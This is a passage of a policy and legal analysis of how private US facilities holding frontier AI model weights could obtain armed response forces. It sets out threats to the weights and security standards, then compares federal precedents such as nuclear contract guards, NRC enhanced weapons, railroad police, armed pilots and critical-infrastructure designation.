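# Legal routes to an armed response force for private facilities that hold frontier AI model weights

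## What is an armed response force for, and what powers do private guards lack?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time, and most of its value lies in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. In the United States, the companies that train these models keep the weights in privately owned data centers and laboratories ("weight facilities"), where guards have little more legal power than guards at a warehouse. Security researchers have warned that foreign states may try to take or destroy the weights, possibly by force. The legal question is how a private facility could get an armed response force, meaning guards who stay on site to stop an attack in progress, with the legal authority to do so. Possible routes include designation as critical infrastructure, federal police, guards sworn in as deputy marshals,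 the National Guard, defense-contractor status, a move onto government land, and a new statute. Which of them would help depends on what the force has to do and what ordinary guards cannot already do.

### Who wants the weights, and how they might get them

Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who steals the weights avoids the training cost. He also avoids the developer's monitoring and restrictions, which is probably the larger attraction for a criminal group that wants help with fraud or hacking.

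States have further reasons to target these facilities. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names China and Russia as likely adversaries that might steal intellectual property or sabotage AI systems that armed forces and industry depend on. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, are most concerned with a laboratory close to automating AI research. A rival government would want such a laboratory's model, or want to make sure that nobody else had it.

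RAND collected 38 ways to get at model weights and sorted them into nine categories. Most exploit software flaws, stolen passwords, suppliers or people, and only two involve open force. Even in the category for unauthorized physical access, five of the seven methods rely on stealth or technical skill. For instance, attackers posing as overnight janitors once planted keystroke recorders at a London bank.

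The first is the armed break-in, in which trained people drug or overpower the guards. RAND's example is a Chicago data facility where robbers incapacitated the guard and took server equipment, the fourth break-in there in two years. The second is military takeover. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centers across the country and held at gunpoint any employees who resisted. RAND judges that a takeover would not be too difficult for a state, which has people trained for much harder targets, but that the state would face severe consequences because retaliation is likely. An armed break-in is also riskier for its sponsor than a quiet one, because investigators can more easily trace well-trained raiders to whoever sent them.

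Guards do little against the other routes. They cannot detect an intruder on the network or tell whether a supplier tampered with a chip before delivery. They will not stop a bribed employee with a valid badge unless the facility also searches bags and forbids people to work alone. They also do not protect copies kept elsewhere. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, mentions weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected that practice to become less common.

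Network security cannot replace physical security either. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. Success on the network side may even push attackers toward physical theft. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that caps the flow of data out of the rooms where weights are stored, so that copying a model over the network would take impractically long. If that works, carrying the storage out of the building becomes relatively more attractive. The likelihood of a raid is very uncertain, and the experts RAND interviewed gave widely varying answers about physical access, though they mostly agreed about ordinary hacking.

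### Detection, delay and response

Engineers design physical security so that sensors detect intruders, walls and locked doors delay them, and responders stop them. This works only if the barriers left after the first alarm delay the intruders for longer than the responders take to arrive.

In a hypothetical weight facility, intruders trip an alarm at the outer fence and need 8 more minutes to reach the servers. Police take 12 minutes to arrive, which is too late, but an on-site force takes only 3. If the fence sensor fails and the first alarm comes from an inner door, 2 minutes from the servers, the on-site force is also too late. If the fence alarm works and the company has no on-site force but installs doors that hold for another 5 minutes, the intruders need 13 minutes and the police arrive one minute before they reach the servers. Concrete and steel can therefore substitute for guards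 up to a point, though explosives reduce the delay they provide.

Arriving in time is only half of it. A common formula for the effectiveness of a site's protection is

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralization),

where the first factor is the chance that responders reach the attackers before they finish, and the second is the chance that the responders then stop them. A force with a 90 percent chance of arriving in time and an even chance of winning the fight protects the site 45 percent of the time. Two patrol officers who meet eight trained raiders may score well on the first factor and badly on the second. Weapons, training and the rules on force all act on the second.

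The 8 minutes in the example cover only the way in, which is the right measure for sabotage. A saboteur is nearly finished when he reaches the servers, and he may not need to get that far, because power and cooling equipment often stands outdoors, within rifle range of the fence. A thief also has to take the weights and get out. If he needs 6 minutes at the racks and 4 more to get back to the fence, he takes 18 minutes in total, and police who arrive after 12 find him still inside. A force that only has to prevent theft can therefore seal the exits and wait for help. Preventing sabotage takes more guards, stationed closer to the equipment, because they must keep attackers from reaching it.

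Two problems complicate this division. Encryption can make stolen drives useless, but RAND cautions that it does not by itself defeat someone with physical access, who may leave a hidden device behind to capture the keys later. A thief who finds a working link to the outside can also send the weights out without carrying anything past the fence, and arresting the people in the building afterward does not bring that copy back.

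### What current security standards require

RAND's report also defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop. Guarding increases with every level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Guarding of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Whatever the cloud provider's data center has |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guarded data centers; only authorized people enter |
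| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | Guards or locks at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | More guarding than SL3, by people and digital systems |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Significantly more guarding than SL4; supervised access for everyone |

RAND's overview of the levels sets no number of guards, no weapons and no response time.

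The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 from a nonprofit task force, is more specific. Its physical security requirements draw on ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Areas that hold weights need an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, with motion sensors inside. Every entrance needs a pair of interlocking doors, and two authorized people must be present at all times. When an alarm sounds, responders must arrive within 5 minutes if protected material is stored openly in the room, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. A running server hall seems closer to open storage, which suggests the 5-minute limit.

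The draft doesn't require armed guards or an on-site response force, and it doesn't specify who answers the alarm. In the invented facility, police who arrive in 12 minutes meet the 15-minute limit but are 4 minutes too late to stop the intruders. An unarmed guard with a radio could satisfy even the 5-minute limit. The omission is hard to reconcile with the draft's threat model, which includes physical intrusion and adversaries with budgets of up to $1 billion. Part of the explanation may be that this first version concentrates on things that take years to build or buy. The draft also suggests that companies may need government help, but chiefly with vetting their staff.

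Other documents leave the same gap. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The draft covers the computing environment but leaves the site perimeter and the building to a "correlative initiative". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reports as its main finding that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training.

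Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* comes closest to addressing the legal question. Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 study, wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined major power. He proposed government-owned data centers with the Defense Department responsible for physical security, after a feasibility study that would include legal authorities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about the engineering, although the sites it describes would still need people to respond to alarms. According to that study, proven technology is enough to build dedicated SL5 sites that run finished models, if their users accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

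### Attacks so far

The clearest physical attacks on large commercial data centers came from the air. On March 1, 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf with drones. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, judged this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, which also reports that Iran confirmed the targeting. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes outages in banking and payments.

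Accounts differ slightly on how many sites were struck. Kahn writes that drones or missiles struck three sites, while Amazon's statement, in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), describes two direct hits in the UAE and damage in Bahrain from a drone that landed nearby. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the Bahrain damage to debris.

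These strikes are good evidence that a state will attack a private American company's data centers in wartime, but poor evidence that those sites need an armed response force. Guards with rifles cannot do much about a military drone, and air defense is a job for armed forces. The strikes were also sabotage, and there is no sign that the attackers tried to take anything.

Few such attacks are on record in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that Iran warned other American technology companies that they could be next, and that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center. That attack was on a person and came out of a local dispute. A more relevant case is that of Seth Pendley, a Texas man who pleaded guilty in 2021 after he tried to get explosives to blow up an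 Amazon data center in Virginia. His supplier was an undercover FBI employee, so investigators stopped him long before any guard could have. The Chicago robbers took hardware. None of these attackers came for model weights, and the case for an armed force rests mainly on what the weights may be worth to a state in the next few years. A company or legislature that waits for a first raid will act too late to stop it, but acting now means paying for protection against a kind of attack that has not yet happened.

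### What state law gives an ordinary guard

State law governs most private guards. Most states license guards or the firms that employ them, and usually require further training and a permit before a guard may carry a gun. A license seldom adds police powers, although Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers, lets a registered armed security officer arrest people for offenses he witnesses on the premises he protects.

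Elsewhere, guards mostly rely on citizen's arrest, the power any private person has. California's version is typical. A private person may arrest someone who commits an offense in his presence. If he suspects someone of a felony he did not see, the arrest is lawful only if someone actually committed that felony, whereas a police officer needs only probable cause to believe that someone did. A guard who is mistaken may owe damages for false imprisonment.

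Deadly force is force that a reasonable person would expect to cause death or serious injury. Generally, nobody may use it to protect property alone. In the best-known case, *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a trespasser wounded by a spring-loaded shotgun in an empty farmhouse. Texas is an exception. Its penal code permits deadly force against burglary and some other property crimes if the owner reasonably believes that nothing else will protect or recover the property.

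The rule still allows guards to shoot back in defense of themselves and their colleagues if raiders come in shooting, and they need no special authority for that. The harder case is an intruder who threatens nobody, such as an unarmed man running for the fence with a bag of drives. In most states a private guard may chase him but may not shoot him. A police officer has little more freedom to shoot, because under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) the Constitution forbids police to shoot a fleeing suspect who poses no significant threat of death or serious injury. Police status alone would therefore not let guards shoot him. They would need a rule that treats the loss of the weights as itself a danger to life, much as federal rules already do for the theft of nuclear weapons material.

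### The five parts of authority

The loose phrase "real authority" covers weapons, arrest, rules on force, protection from liability, and territory. A legal route that supplies one of these may not supply the rest.

A licensed guard can usually carry a handgun, and in many states a rifle, but federal law bars private ownership of machine guns made after May 1986, and several states restrict semiautomatic rifles and large magazines. Congress has made exceptions for guards at nuclear sites. Federal law also treats drones as aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down may commit a federal crime.

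Arrest authority, meaning a broader power to seize people than ordinary citizens have, matters most before and after an attack. It lets a guard hold someone he reasonably suspects of a felony, such as a man who has photographed the fence three nights in a row and has bolt cutters in his car, without risking a damages claim against his employer if the suspicion is wrong. It adds little during a firefight, when the rules on force matter more because they determine whether a guard may shoot someone who is stealing weights or about to destroy the machines that hold them, or must wait until that person threatens a life.

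A private guard who shoots the wrong person faces state prosecutors and a civil suit, and his employer probably faces the suit too. Public officers can often plead qualified immunity, a defense that spares officials damages unless they broke clearly established law. Without such protection, guards may hesitate because they expect a mistake to ruin them, and a 3-minute response can turn into a 6-minute one. But the protection also means that people shot by mistake may go uncompensated.

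A company can order strangers off its own land, but its guards' special standing mostly ends at the boundary. The electrical substation down the road may belong to a utility, and raiders who get away will do so on public highways. The SL5 draft would also have companies move large sets of weights between sites on encrypted physical media. A truck carrying them may cross several states, each with its own rules on who may guard it and with what weapons.

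Three tests apply to any route that promises some or all of these powers: feasibility, cost and accountability. Feasibility depends on whether existing law allows the arrangement for a private weight facility, whose consent it needs, and how long it would take. Cost covers how much it takes to keep a force on duty day and night, and whether the company or the taxpayer pays. Accountability covers who investigates a shooting, whether people the force injures can sue, and who can take away its guns and powers.

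## How does federal law already arm privately employed guards?

Congress has repeatedly given police-like powers to private companies' employees. Contract guards carry guns at nuclear weapons sites, the national oil reserve and NASA centers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants, may let their guards carry machine guns. Railroads employ their own police, and airline pilots can volunteer to become armed federal officers. Together, these laws give all five parts of authority to people who are not government employees. None of them covers a weight facility, usually because Congress wrote them to protect other kinds of property.

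### Contract guards on federal property

The Energy Department hires contractors to guard most of its nuclear weapons sites. Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, allows the department to authorize its own staff and the employees of contractors and subcontractors "at any tier" to carry firearms. A guard may therefore work for a security firm several contracts away from the government. Because these guards hold their weapons under federal authority, the ban on newer machine guns does not stop the department from issuing such guns to them.

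A guard armed under section 161k may also arrest people without a warrant for a federal offense committed in his presence, or for a federal felony he has reasonable ground to believe they have committed or are committing. This is roughly a police officer's standard, and it avoids the main danger of a citizen's arrest for the guard. But a contractor's guard may arrest someone only while that person is in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it, so he cannot arrest a suspect across town the next day. He may enforce only the laws on United States property in the custody of the department, the NRC or their contractors, and the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act.

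The department's implementing regulation, *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the offenses for which its guards may make arrests. These include theft or destruction of government property, sabotage, certain explosives offenses, trespass on department sites and disclosure of secret nuclear data. The list omits theft of trade secrets, economic espionage and computer fraud, the federal crimes that someone who copied a company's weights would most obviously commit. For other offenses, a guard must rely on citizen's arrest, a state commission as a peace officer, or deputation by the US Marshals Service or another federal agency.

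Contract guards have slightly less arrest power than federal ones. A rule in the Federal Register (2015) added assault on a federal officer to the list of offenses for which guards may make arrests, but only for guards who are federal employees. The department skipped the usual public comment period and put the rule into effect on the day of publication because it wanted the agents who escort nuclear shipments to have the power immediately. An agency can change such details quickly when a statute authorizes it to, but only within the limits Congress set.

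Those limits exclude privately owned weights. Under section 161k, a contractor's guards may carry firearms only to protect "property under the jurisdiction of the United States" that is "located at facilities owned by or contracted to the United States" or in transit to or from them. An AI company owns its weights, and either the company or a landlord owns the building. The guards work for the company or a security firm it hired, and neither guards anything for the Energy Department.

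Courts would probably not read "under the jurisdiction of the United States" to cover everything on American soil, though a lawyer for the company might argue for that reading. The phrase would then exclude nothing inside the country, and courts generally avoid readings that leave a statute's words without effect. Even if a court accepted the argument, the arrest clause is limited to property "of the United States" and to nuclear offenses, so the company's guards could carry guns but arrest almost nobody.

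A contract might do more if an AI company sold the department a copy of its model and stored that copy in a server hall under contract to the department. The government's copy would probably count as federal property at a contracted facility, and the department could arm guards for it if it judged this necessary for the common defense and security. The company's other copies in the hall would benefit only from the guards' presence. If a thief took only those copies, the guards might have no property offense to arrest him for.

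### A separate law for each asset

The history of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the Energy Department's emergency stock of crude oil, suggests that section 161k is narrow in scope. By the 1980s the department had armed contract guards at its nuclear sites, yet it asked Congress for a separate law to cover the reserve. *Oil Reserves* (1987), a report from Congress's audit office (GAO), supported the proposal but recommended that the bill explicitly give the powers to contractors' and subcontractors' guards.

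In 1988 Congress passed *Public Law 100-531*, which is barely more than a page long. It allows guards designated by the Secretary of Energy to carry firearms. They may arrest someone for any federal offense committed in their presence, and for a felony on reasonable grounds if the suspect is in the immediate area or fleeing it. Congress defined the job by the asset, so the guards have these powers while they protect the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, its related facilities or the people there. The law doesn't list specific offenses or specify who must own the property, although in practice the government owns it.

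The same law let the department regulate entry to the reserve and the carrying of weapons or explosives onto it, and made willful violation a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. Federal arrest authority depends on such offenses, because an intruder who has only climbed a fence may have broken no other federal law. Without a rule against entry, a guard would have to wait for him to commit a more serious offense before making a federal arrest.

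This process took more than four years, even though the bill was short, concerned oil that the government already owned, and had the support of both the responsible department and the auditors. The Senate first passed the bill in June 1987, and it became law in October 1988. The Department of Energy published its final rules, *Guidelines for the Exercise of Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force*, in November 1991.

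The current version of those rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (1991), has more on accountability than the statute. Guards must requalify with their weapons twice a year, in daylight and in darkness. A guard who takes part in a firearms incident loses his gun and his arrest authority until an investigation ends. But the manager of the reserve appoints the investigators, and the guidelines create no rights that an injured person could enforce in court, so such an inquiry does more to protect the department from a reckless guard than to hold the department accountable to the public.

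Congress gave NASA similar powers, with a similar limit. Under the U.S. Code's *Permission to carry firearms* (2010), the agency may arm contractors' guards who protect property that the United States owns, at facilities it owns or has under contract. The companion section on arrests, the U.S. Code's *Arrest authority*, also covers property that the United States leases or controls. It might cover a rented building holding NASA's equipment, but it would not cover a company's own servers, even in an adjacent building.

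### When guards may shoot to protect property

Even if guards have arrest authority, what they may do to stop an unarmed man running for the fence with stolen drives depends on what the drives contain and which agency's rules apply.

Energy Department regulations allow guards at nuclear weapons sites to use deadly force only in "extreme necessity", when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used. Under that standard, guards may shoot to defend themselves or others from death or serious injury, much as they could anywhere. They may also shoot when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of a nuclear weapon. The same rule covers special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) in the larger quantities the department grades as Category II or above. Guards may also shoot to stop a thief from escaping with such material.

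The department used a footnote to reconcile this with the constitutional limit on shooting fleeing suspects. It considers these offenses to pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm, which is close to the test the Supreme Court set in *Tennessee v. Garner*. Because the department made that judgment in advance, based on the nature of what the suspect is carrying, a guard does not have to decide whether a fleeing suspect is personally dangerous.

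A footnote does not bind a court on what the Constitution permits, although few judges would dispute this one about plutonium. The argument would be harder to make for model weights, because the government would have to show that a stolen copy could plausibly lead to deaths. Other steps would have to follow the theft before anyone died, such as getting the model to run and finding someone willing to use it for an attack. The argument would be stronger for a model with proven ability to help make weapons than for frontier models as a class.

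The department's regulations apply to guards who protect classified documents and data as well as nuclear weapons, but they do not list classified information among the property that justifies deadly force. If a thief carries off a drive full of warhead designs and threatens nobody, the guards may chase and tackle him, but the property rules do not let them shoot. Model weights are also information on a drive, so this is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants nuclear-style rules to protect weights.

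Defense Department policy offers a better precedent. It has long allowed deadly force to prevent the theft or sabotage of assets it designates as vital to national security. Its examples include restricted areas that hold sensitive codes, so the protected asset need not be explosive. However, the category is for the military's own assets, and it requires an official decision that their loss would seriously jeopardize a defense mission.

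Other federal rules allow guards to use deadly force only to protect people. Guards at the oil reserve may use it against an imminent threat of death or serious injury to themselves or others at the site, but not to save the oil. NASA's rule, *Use of deadly force* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, also forbids its guards to shoot solely to stop a fleeing suspect or to disable a moving vehicle. A spacecraft can cost billions of dollars, so high value and federal ownership have evidently not been enough to get an exception for property. An AI company is therefore unlikely to get one by pointing to what its model cost to train.

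### Heavier weapons at private nuclear plants

Most commercial nuclear plants, like facilities that hold model weights, belong to private companies. These companies hire and pay the guards, either directly or through a security firm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires them to keep armed responders on site, but until 2005 those guards were subject to the same federal and state gun laws as other private guards.

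Section 161A of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added later and which is codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorize a licensee's guards, including contractors' employees, to possess and use machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, semiautomatic assault weapons and large-capacity magazines. The authorization overrides the federal machine gun ban and preempts state and local law, so an authorized plant in New York or California can equip its guards with magazines that state law would otherwise forbid.

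Each guard must pass a fingerprint-based background check and complete the required training. The guard must also be protecting a facility that the NRC has designated, or material or other property that it has found significant for defense or public safety. Federal ownership is not a condition. Congress relied on the license and the NRC's designation to determine which private guards could have the weapons.

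Section 161A covers guards' weapons but gives them no arrest power, sets no rule on deadly force and provides no protection from lawsuits. Under NRC regulations, plant guards are to use deadly force in defense of themselves or others, or as state or federal law otherwise allows. A guard with a machine gun at a private reactor may thus have much the same legal grounds for firing it as a guard with a pistol at a shopping mall in the same state. Some states have passed their own laws for these guards. Arizona's, for instance, justifies deadly force at commercial nuclear plants to prevent a number of serious crimes there, including terrorism.

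The law was also slow to take effect. Congress made it depend on guidelines approved by the Attorney General, which came into force in September 2009, four years after enactment. The NRC then granted preemption to several plants by individual order, but did not finish its general rule until 2023. That rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Authorization for use of enhanced weapons and preemption of firearms laws*, still requires each plant to apply.

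An AI company probably could not use section 161A to protect its model weights, even if it bought a reactor to power its data center and became the licensee. It could argue that the weights were property of significance to the common defense, since the phrase "other property" in the section is not limited to nuclear equipment. NRC's *Guidelines on the Use of Firearms by Security Personnel* repeat the phrase when they describe which property of a licensee the law can protect. But the NRC can use section 161A only in carrying out its own duties, which concern nuclear energy, and it would have little reason to judge the importance of a language model. Most AI companies also buy nuclear power from someone else's plant and hold no license.

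### Railroad police

Railroad police, unlike plant guards, have authority to arrest people who threaten private property. They work for the railroad, but a state commissions them as police officers. According to the *Railroad Police Fact Sheet* (2025) from AAR, the freight railroads' trade association, they have full powers of arrest and investigation on and off railroad property. The arrangement dates to an 1865 Pennsylvania law that gave them authority throughout the state.

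Because railroads cross state lines, Congress in 1990 let railroad police officers commissioned by one state use their powers in others. Police Chief Magazine describes the change as a way to make their work more efficient. Under the current text of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, these officers may enforce the laws of any jurisdiction where the railroad owns property. They have the powers of a local police officer there, as long as they are protecting the railroad's people, its property, the freight in its possession or defense material moving by rail. Since 2015 the law has also covered officers who work for the railroad under contract.

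The second state has little control over whether a railroad police officer can act there. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the officer's authority began when that state received written notice from the railroad, with details of his training and photographs of his badge. The state that commissioned him has more control, because it sets the training standards and can revoke the commission.

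The railroad model is appealing for protecting weights because a company could get officers commissioned in one state, use them at its sites in others, and have them follow a truck of encrypted drives between those sites. But a railroad's officers have powers only in states where it owns property, though in those states they may also protect property it leases. Many AI companies rent their server halls, so a copy of the railroad statute would give their officers no powers in states where the companies were only tenants.

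Congress did not authorize heavy weapons or provide a liability shield, and the officers may use deadly force only as local police may. Congress also did not create the underlying commission, which depends on each state's willingness to commission company employees as police officers.

Some states give police powers to employees of businesses other than railroads. North Carolina commissions company police. In Virginia, a business can ask a circuit court to appoint its guards as special conservators of the peace, whose powers the court limits to particular places. A facility holding model weights could apply in either state today, and in Virginia the appointment would give its guards more than the arrest power that registered armed officers already have. Without a federal law extending them, though, those powers would reach no farther than the state line.

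In 1866 Pennsylvania extended its railroad law to collieries and ironworks, whose owners used the new Coal and Iron Police against their own workers. The force became notorious for violence against strikers, and Governor Gifford Pinchot revoked its commissions in 1931. Most of the trouble arose because the job was too broad. A modern law could limit guards to stopping attacks on the weights, and keep them away from labor disputes and from employees who talk to journalists.

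### Armed airline pilots

After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, many pilots wanted guns in the cockpit, and Congress allowed them in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Under section 44921 of title 49, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trains airline volunteers and deputizes them as "federal flight deck officers". They remain airline employees and get no federal pay for the role, but the government pays for their training and equipment. They may carry their firearms in any state, regardless of its gun laws.

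They may use force, including lethal force, only to defend the flight deck, and the TSA sets the rules for doing so. The statute gives them no separate power to arrest people, and they do not patrol the cabin or the airport. The justification is that a hijacker who breaks through the cockpit door will finish long before any police officer can help. The same comparison between how long an attacker needs and how long responders take applies to a server hall, though the cockpit is an extreme case.

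The rules on lawsuits are the most useful part for a weight facility. A pilot who shoots someone while defending the flight deck is liable for damages only if he acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct. The airline is not liable for his use of the gun or his failure to use it. A passenger hit by a stray bullet can instead sue the United States, because the law treats the pilot as a federal employee in such suits, although the usual exceptions to federal liability apply.

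This is better for bystanders than immunity alone, but it is easier to justify for pilots than for a company's guards. A pilot may go a career without drawing the weapon, while guards on duty day and night at a large site would meet trespassers, protesters and confused delivery drivers. If taxpayers paid for the guards' mistakes, the company would have less reason to train them well.

### How close each model comes

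The table compares the five models. "Life" means an imminent danger of death or serious injury to a person.

| Model | What they guard, and where | Weapons | Arrest authority | Deadly force | Liability shield in the federal statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 161k contract guards | Federal property at federal or contracted sites, and in transit | Firearms that the department authorizes | Listed federal offenses, at the scene or in direct flight | Life; nuclear weapons and larger amounts of nuclear material | None |
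| Section 161A plant guards | Private nuclear facilities and property that the NRC approves | Up to machine guns, despite state law | Whatever state law gives | Mostly state law | None |
| Oil reserve and NASA guards | The federal oil reserve; federal property at NASA sites | Firearms | Federal offenses in their presence; felonies on reasonable grounds | Life | None |
| Railroad police | Railroad people, property and freight, in any state where the railroad owns property | As state law allows | Same as local police | Same as local police | None |
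| Armed pilots | The flight deck | Firearm, in any state | None of its own | Defense of the flight deck | Pilot, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct; airline |

Section 161A and the railroad statute are the closest models for a private owner guarding private property. Section 161A is the better match for a fixed site that expects a military-style raid, because it lets guards have the weapons they would need and overrides state bans on them. The railroad statute is better suited to detaining intruders, pursuing thieves who flee by car and protecting drives in transit, and a company would probably use those powers more often. Neither lets guards shoot an unarmed thief to stop the weights from being stolen. Among these models, only section 161k lets guards use deadly force to prevent theft, and it does so for nuclear weapons and material.

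Private ownership therefore does not rule out an armed force, since Congress has twice accepted it, for nuclear plants and for railroads. Both times, however, a public body already had control over the guards or their employer. The NRC can refuse to approve a plant's weapons and can suspend its license, and a state can withdraw a railroad officer's commission. No federal agency licenses weight facilities, so a similar law would have to designate an agency that could approve the guards and disarm them if they misbehaved.

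## Does critical-infrastructure designation bring armed protection?

The federal government already has a system for identifying private property that the country depends on, and several research groups want it to cover AI. Designation as critical infrastructure would give an AI company a lead federal agency, better information about threats and some reporting duties. It would not give the company's guards weapons or arrest authority, or put federal officers at the site. Designation could matter more later if Congress gave powers to guards at designated facilities.

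### How designation works

In 2001, in what is now section 5195c(e) of Title 42, Congress defined critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States that the incapacity or destruction of" them would do debilitating harm to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Many later laws borrow this definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains, but the definition itself grants no powers.

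Presidents decide which parts of the economy count as critical-infrastructure sectors. There are 16, including energy, communications and commercial facilities, and each has a lead agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the system. President Biden reissued the framework in 2024 as National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which added no sectors (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Before that, a council of 30 departments and agencies had considered adding some, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. A president could add AI by signing another memorandum, which is quick and needs no vote in Congress.

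Because the sectors cover so much of the economy, the government also keeps narrower lists of particular assets. The first, a Homeland Security database, grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and came to include petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2007 Congress required a separate, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the country or a region. The department judges candidates by likely deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and harm to national security. In May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level. The following year, CISA and other users of the list told auditors that it was of little use. The military keeps its own list of assets that its missions depend on.

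The definition of critical infrastructure fits sabotage better than theft. Thieves who copy a model's weights neither disable nor destroy the asset, because the model keeps running for its customers. A large data center could still qualify because an outage would harm hospitals and banks. A laboratory with an unreleased model has a weaker claim, since nobody outside the laboratory depends on the model yet, although a foreign state might want that model most.

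Federal policy has also moved toward resilience, which means adding backups and spare capacity until no single asset is critical. That makes sense for electricity, but every backup copy of model weights is another copy that could be stolen.

### Where AI companies stand

Neither AI nor data centers have their own critical-infrastructure sector, but many data centers already fall within existing sectors, chiefly information technology. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that this leaves them under several lead agencies, with none responsible for leading the response to an attack. A company with a facility that holds model weights can probably call itself critical infrastructure today, but doing so does not change its guards' powers.

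Owners still decide how to guard their buildings. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new security requirements for data centers. CISA had been studying how a data center failure could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown stopped the work.

Some people have confused the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies with the designation of critical infrastructure. The White House removed data centers from that list in August 2026, according to *Белый дом вычеркнул ЦОДы из списка критически важных технологий США* (2026), an account of American reporting by the Russian trade site CNews. Agencies consult the list on export controls, foreign investment and research funding, but it does not affect what counts as critical infrastructure.

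### What a designated company gets

Most of the benefits of designation are information and advice. CISA offers free assessments of physical and computer security, and industry centers pass on warnings. The company pays for any improvements a federal adviser suggests, such as a higher fence. Federal law also lets owners submit sensitive details, such as a plan of guard posts, without exposing them to public-records requests.

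Even these benefits depend on who is in office. In March 2025 the administration abolished the councils where companies and agencies had discussed security confidentially, which drew a backlash from experts and operators (Geller 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). CISA set up a replacement in July 2026. The new councils share information and advise the department, and their initial term is two years (Edwards 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

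Grants for protecting critical infrastructure have mostly gone to governments. From 2005 to 2010, for example, Homeland Security's Buffer Zone Protection Program paid state and local agencies, mainly police, for equipment and planning around high-priority sites. Such grants can help a facility that holds model weights if the local police get better rifles and rehearse their response to a raid with the company, but they don't make the police arrive any sooner.

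In an emergency, infrastructure operators may get priority on crowded telephone networks, which could make a guard's call for help more likely to get through. CISA plans to expand that service, according to *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, MeriTalk's article on the agency's October 2026 strategy. The government can also use the Defense Production Act to have a supplier fill an essential site's order before others, which might speed up delivery of a replacement transformer after an attack.

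Designation also brings duties. Under a 2022 law, covered companies will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* cites CISA's estimate that the rules will reach more than 300,000 entities, possibly including large retailers. Membership in a sector does not bring police powers; if it did, department store guards would have them. Nuclear plant guards and railroad police get their special powers from other laws.

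State law can give the designation slightly more effect. In Louisiana, for instance, it is a felony to enter listed kinds of critical infrastructure, such as refineries and power plants, without authorization. The state's citizen's arrest law covers only felonies, so a guard at one of those sites may arrest a trespasser he might otherwise only be able to turn away. But each state writes its own list, and a federal designation does not automatically put a data center on it.

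### The chemical-plant program

The federal government can demand extensive physical security without giving guards any powers, as it did under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Congress authorized the program in 2006, fearing that terrorists would blow up a chemical plant or steal material for a bomb. Plants had to tell the Department of Homeland Security if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals. The department sorted the dangerous plants into four tiers and made each plant write a security plan, which inspectors checked. By the end, the program covered roughly 3,200 facilities.

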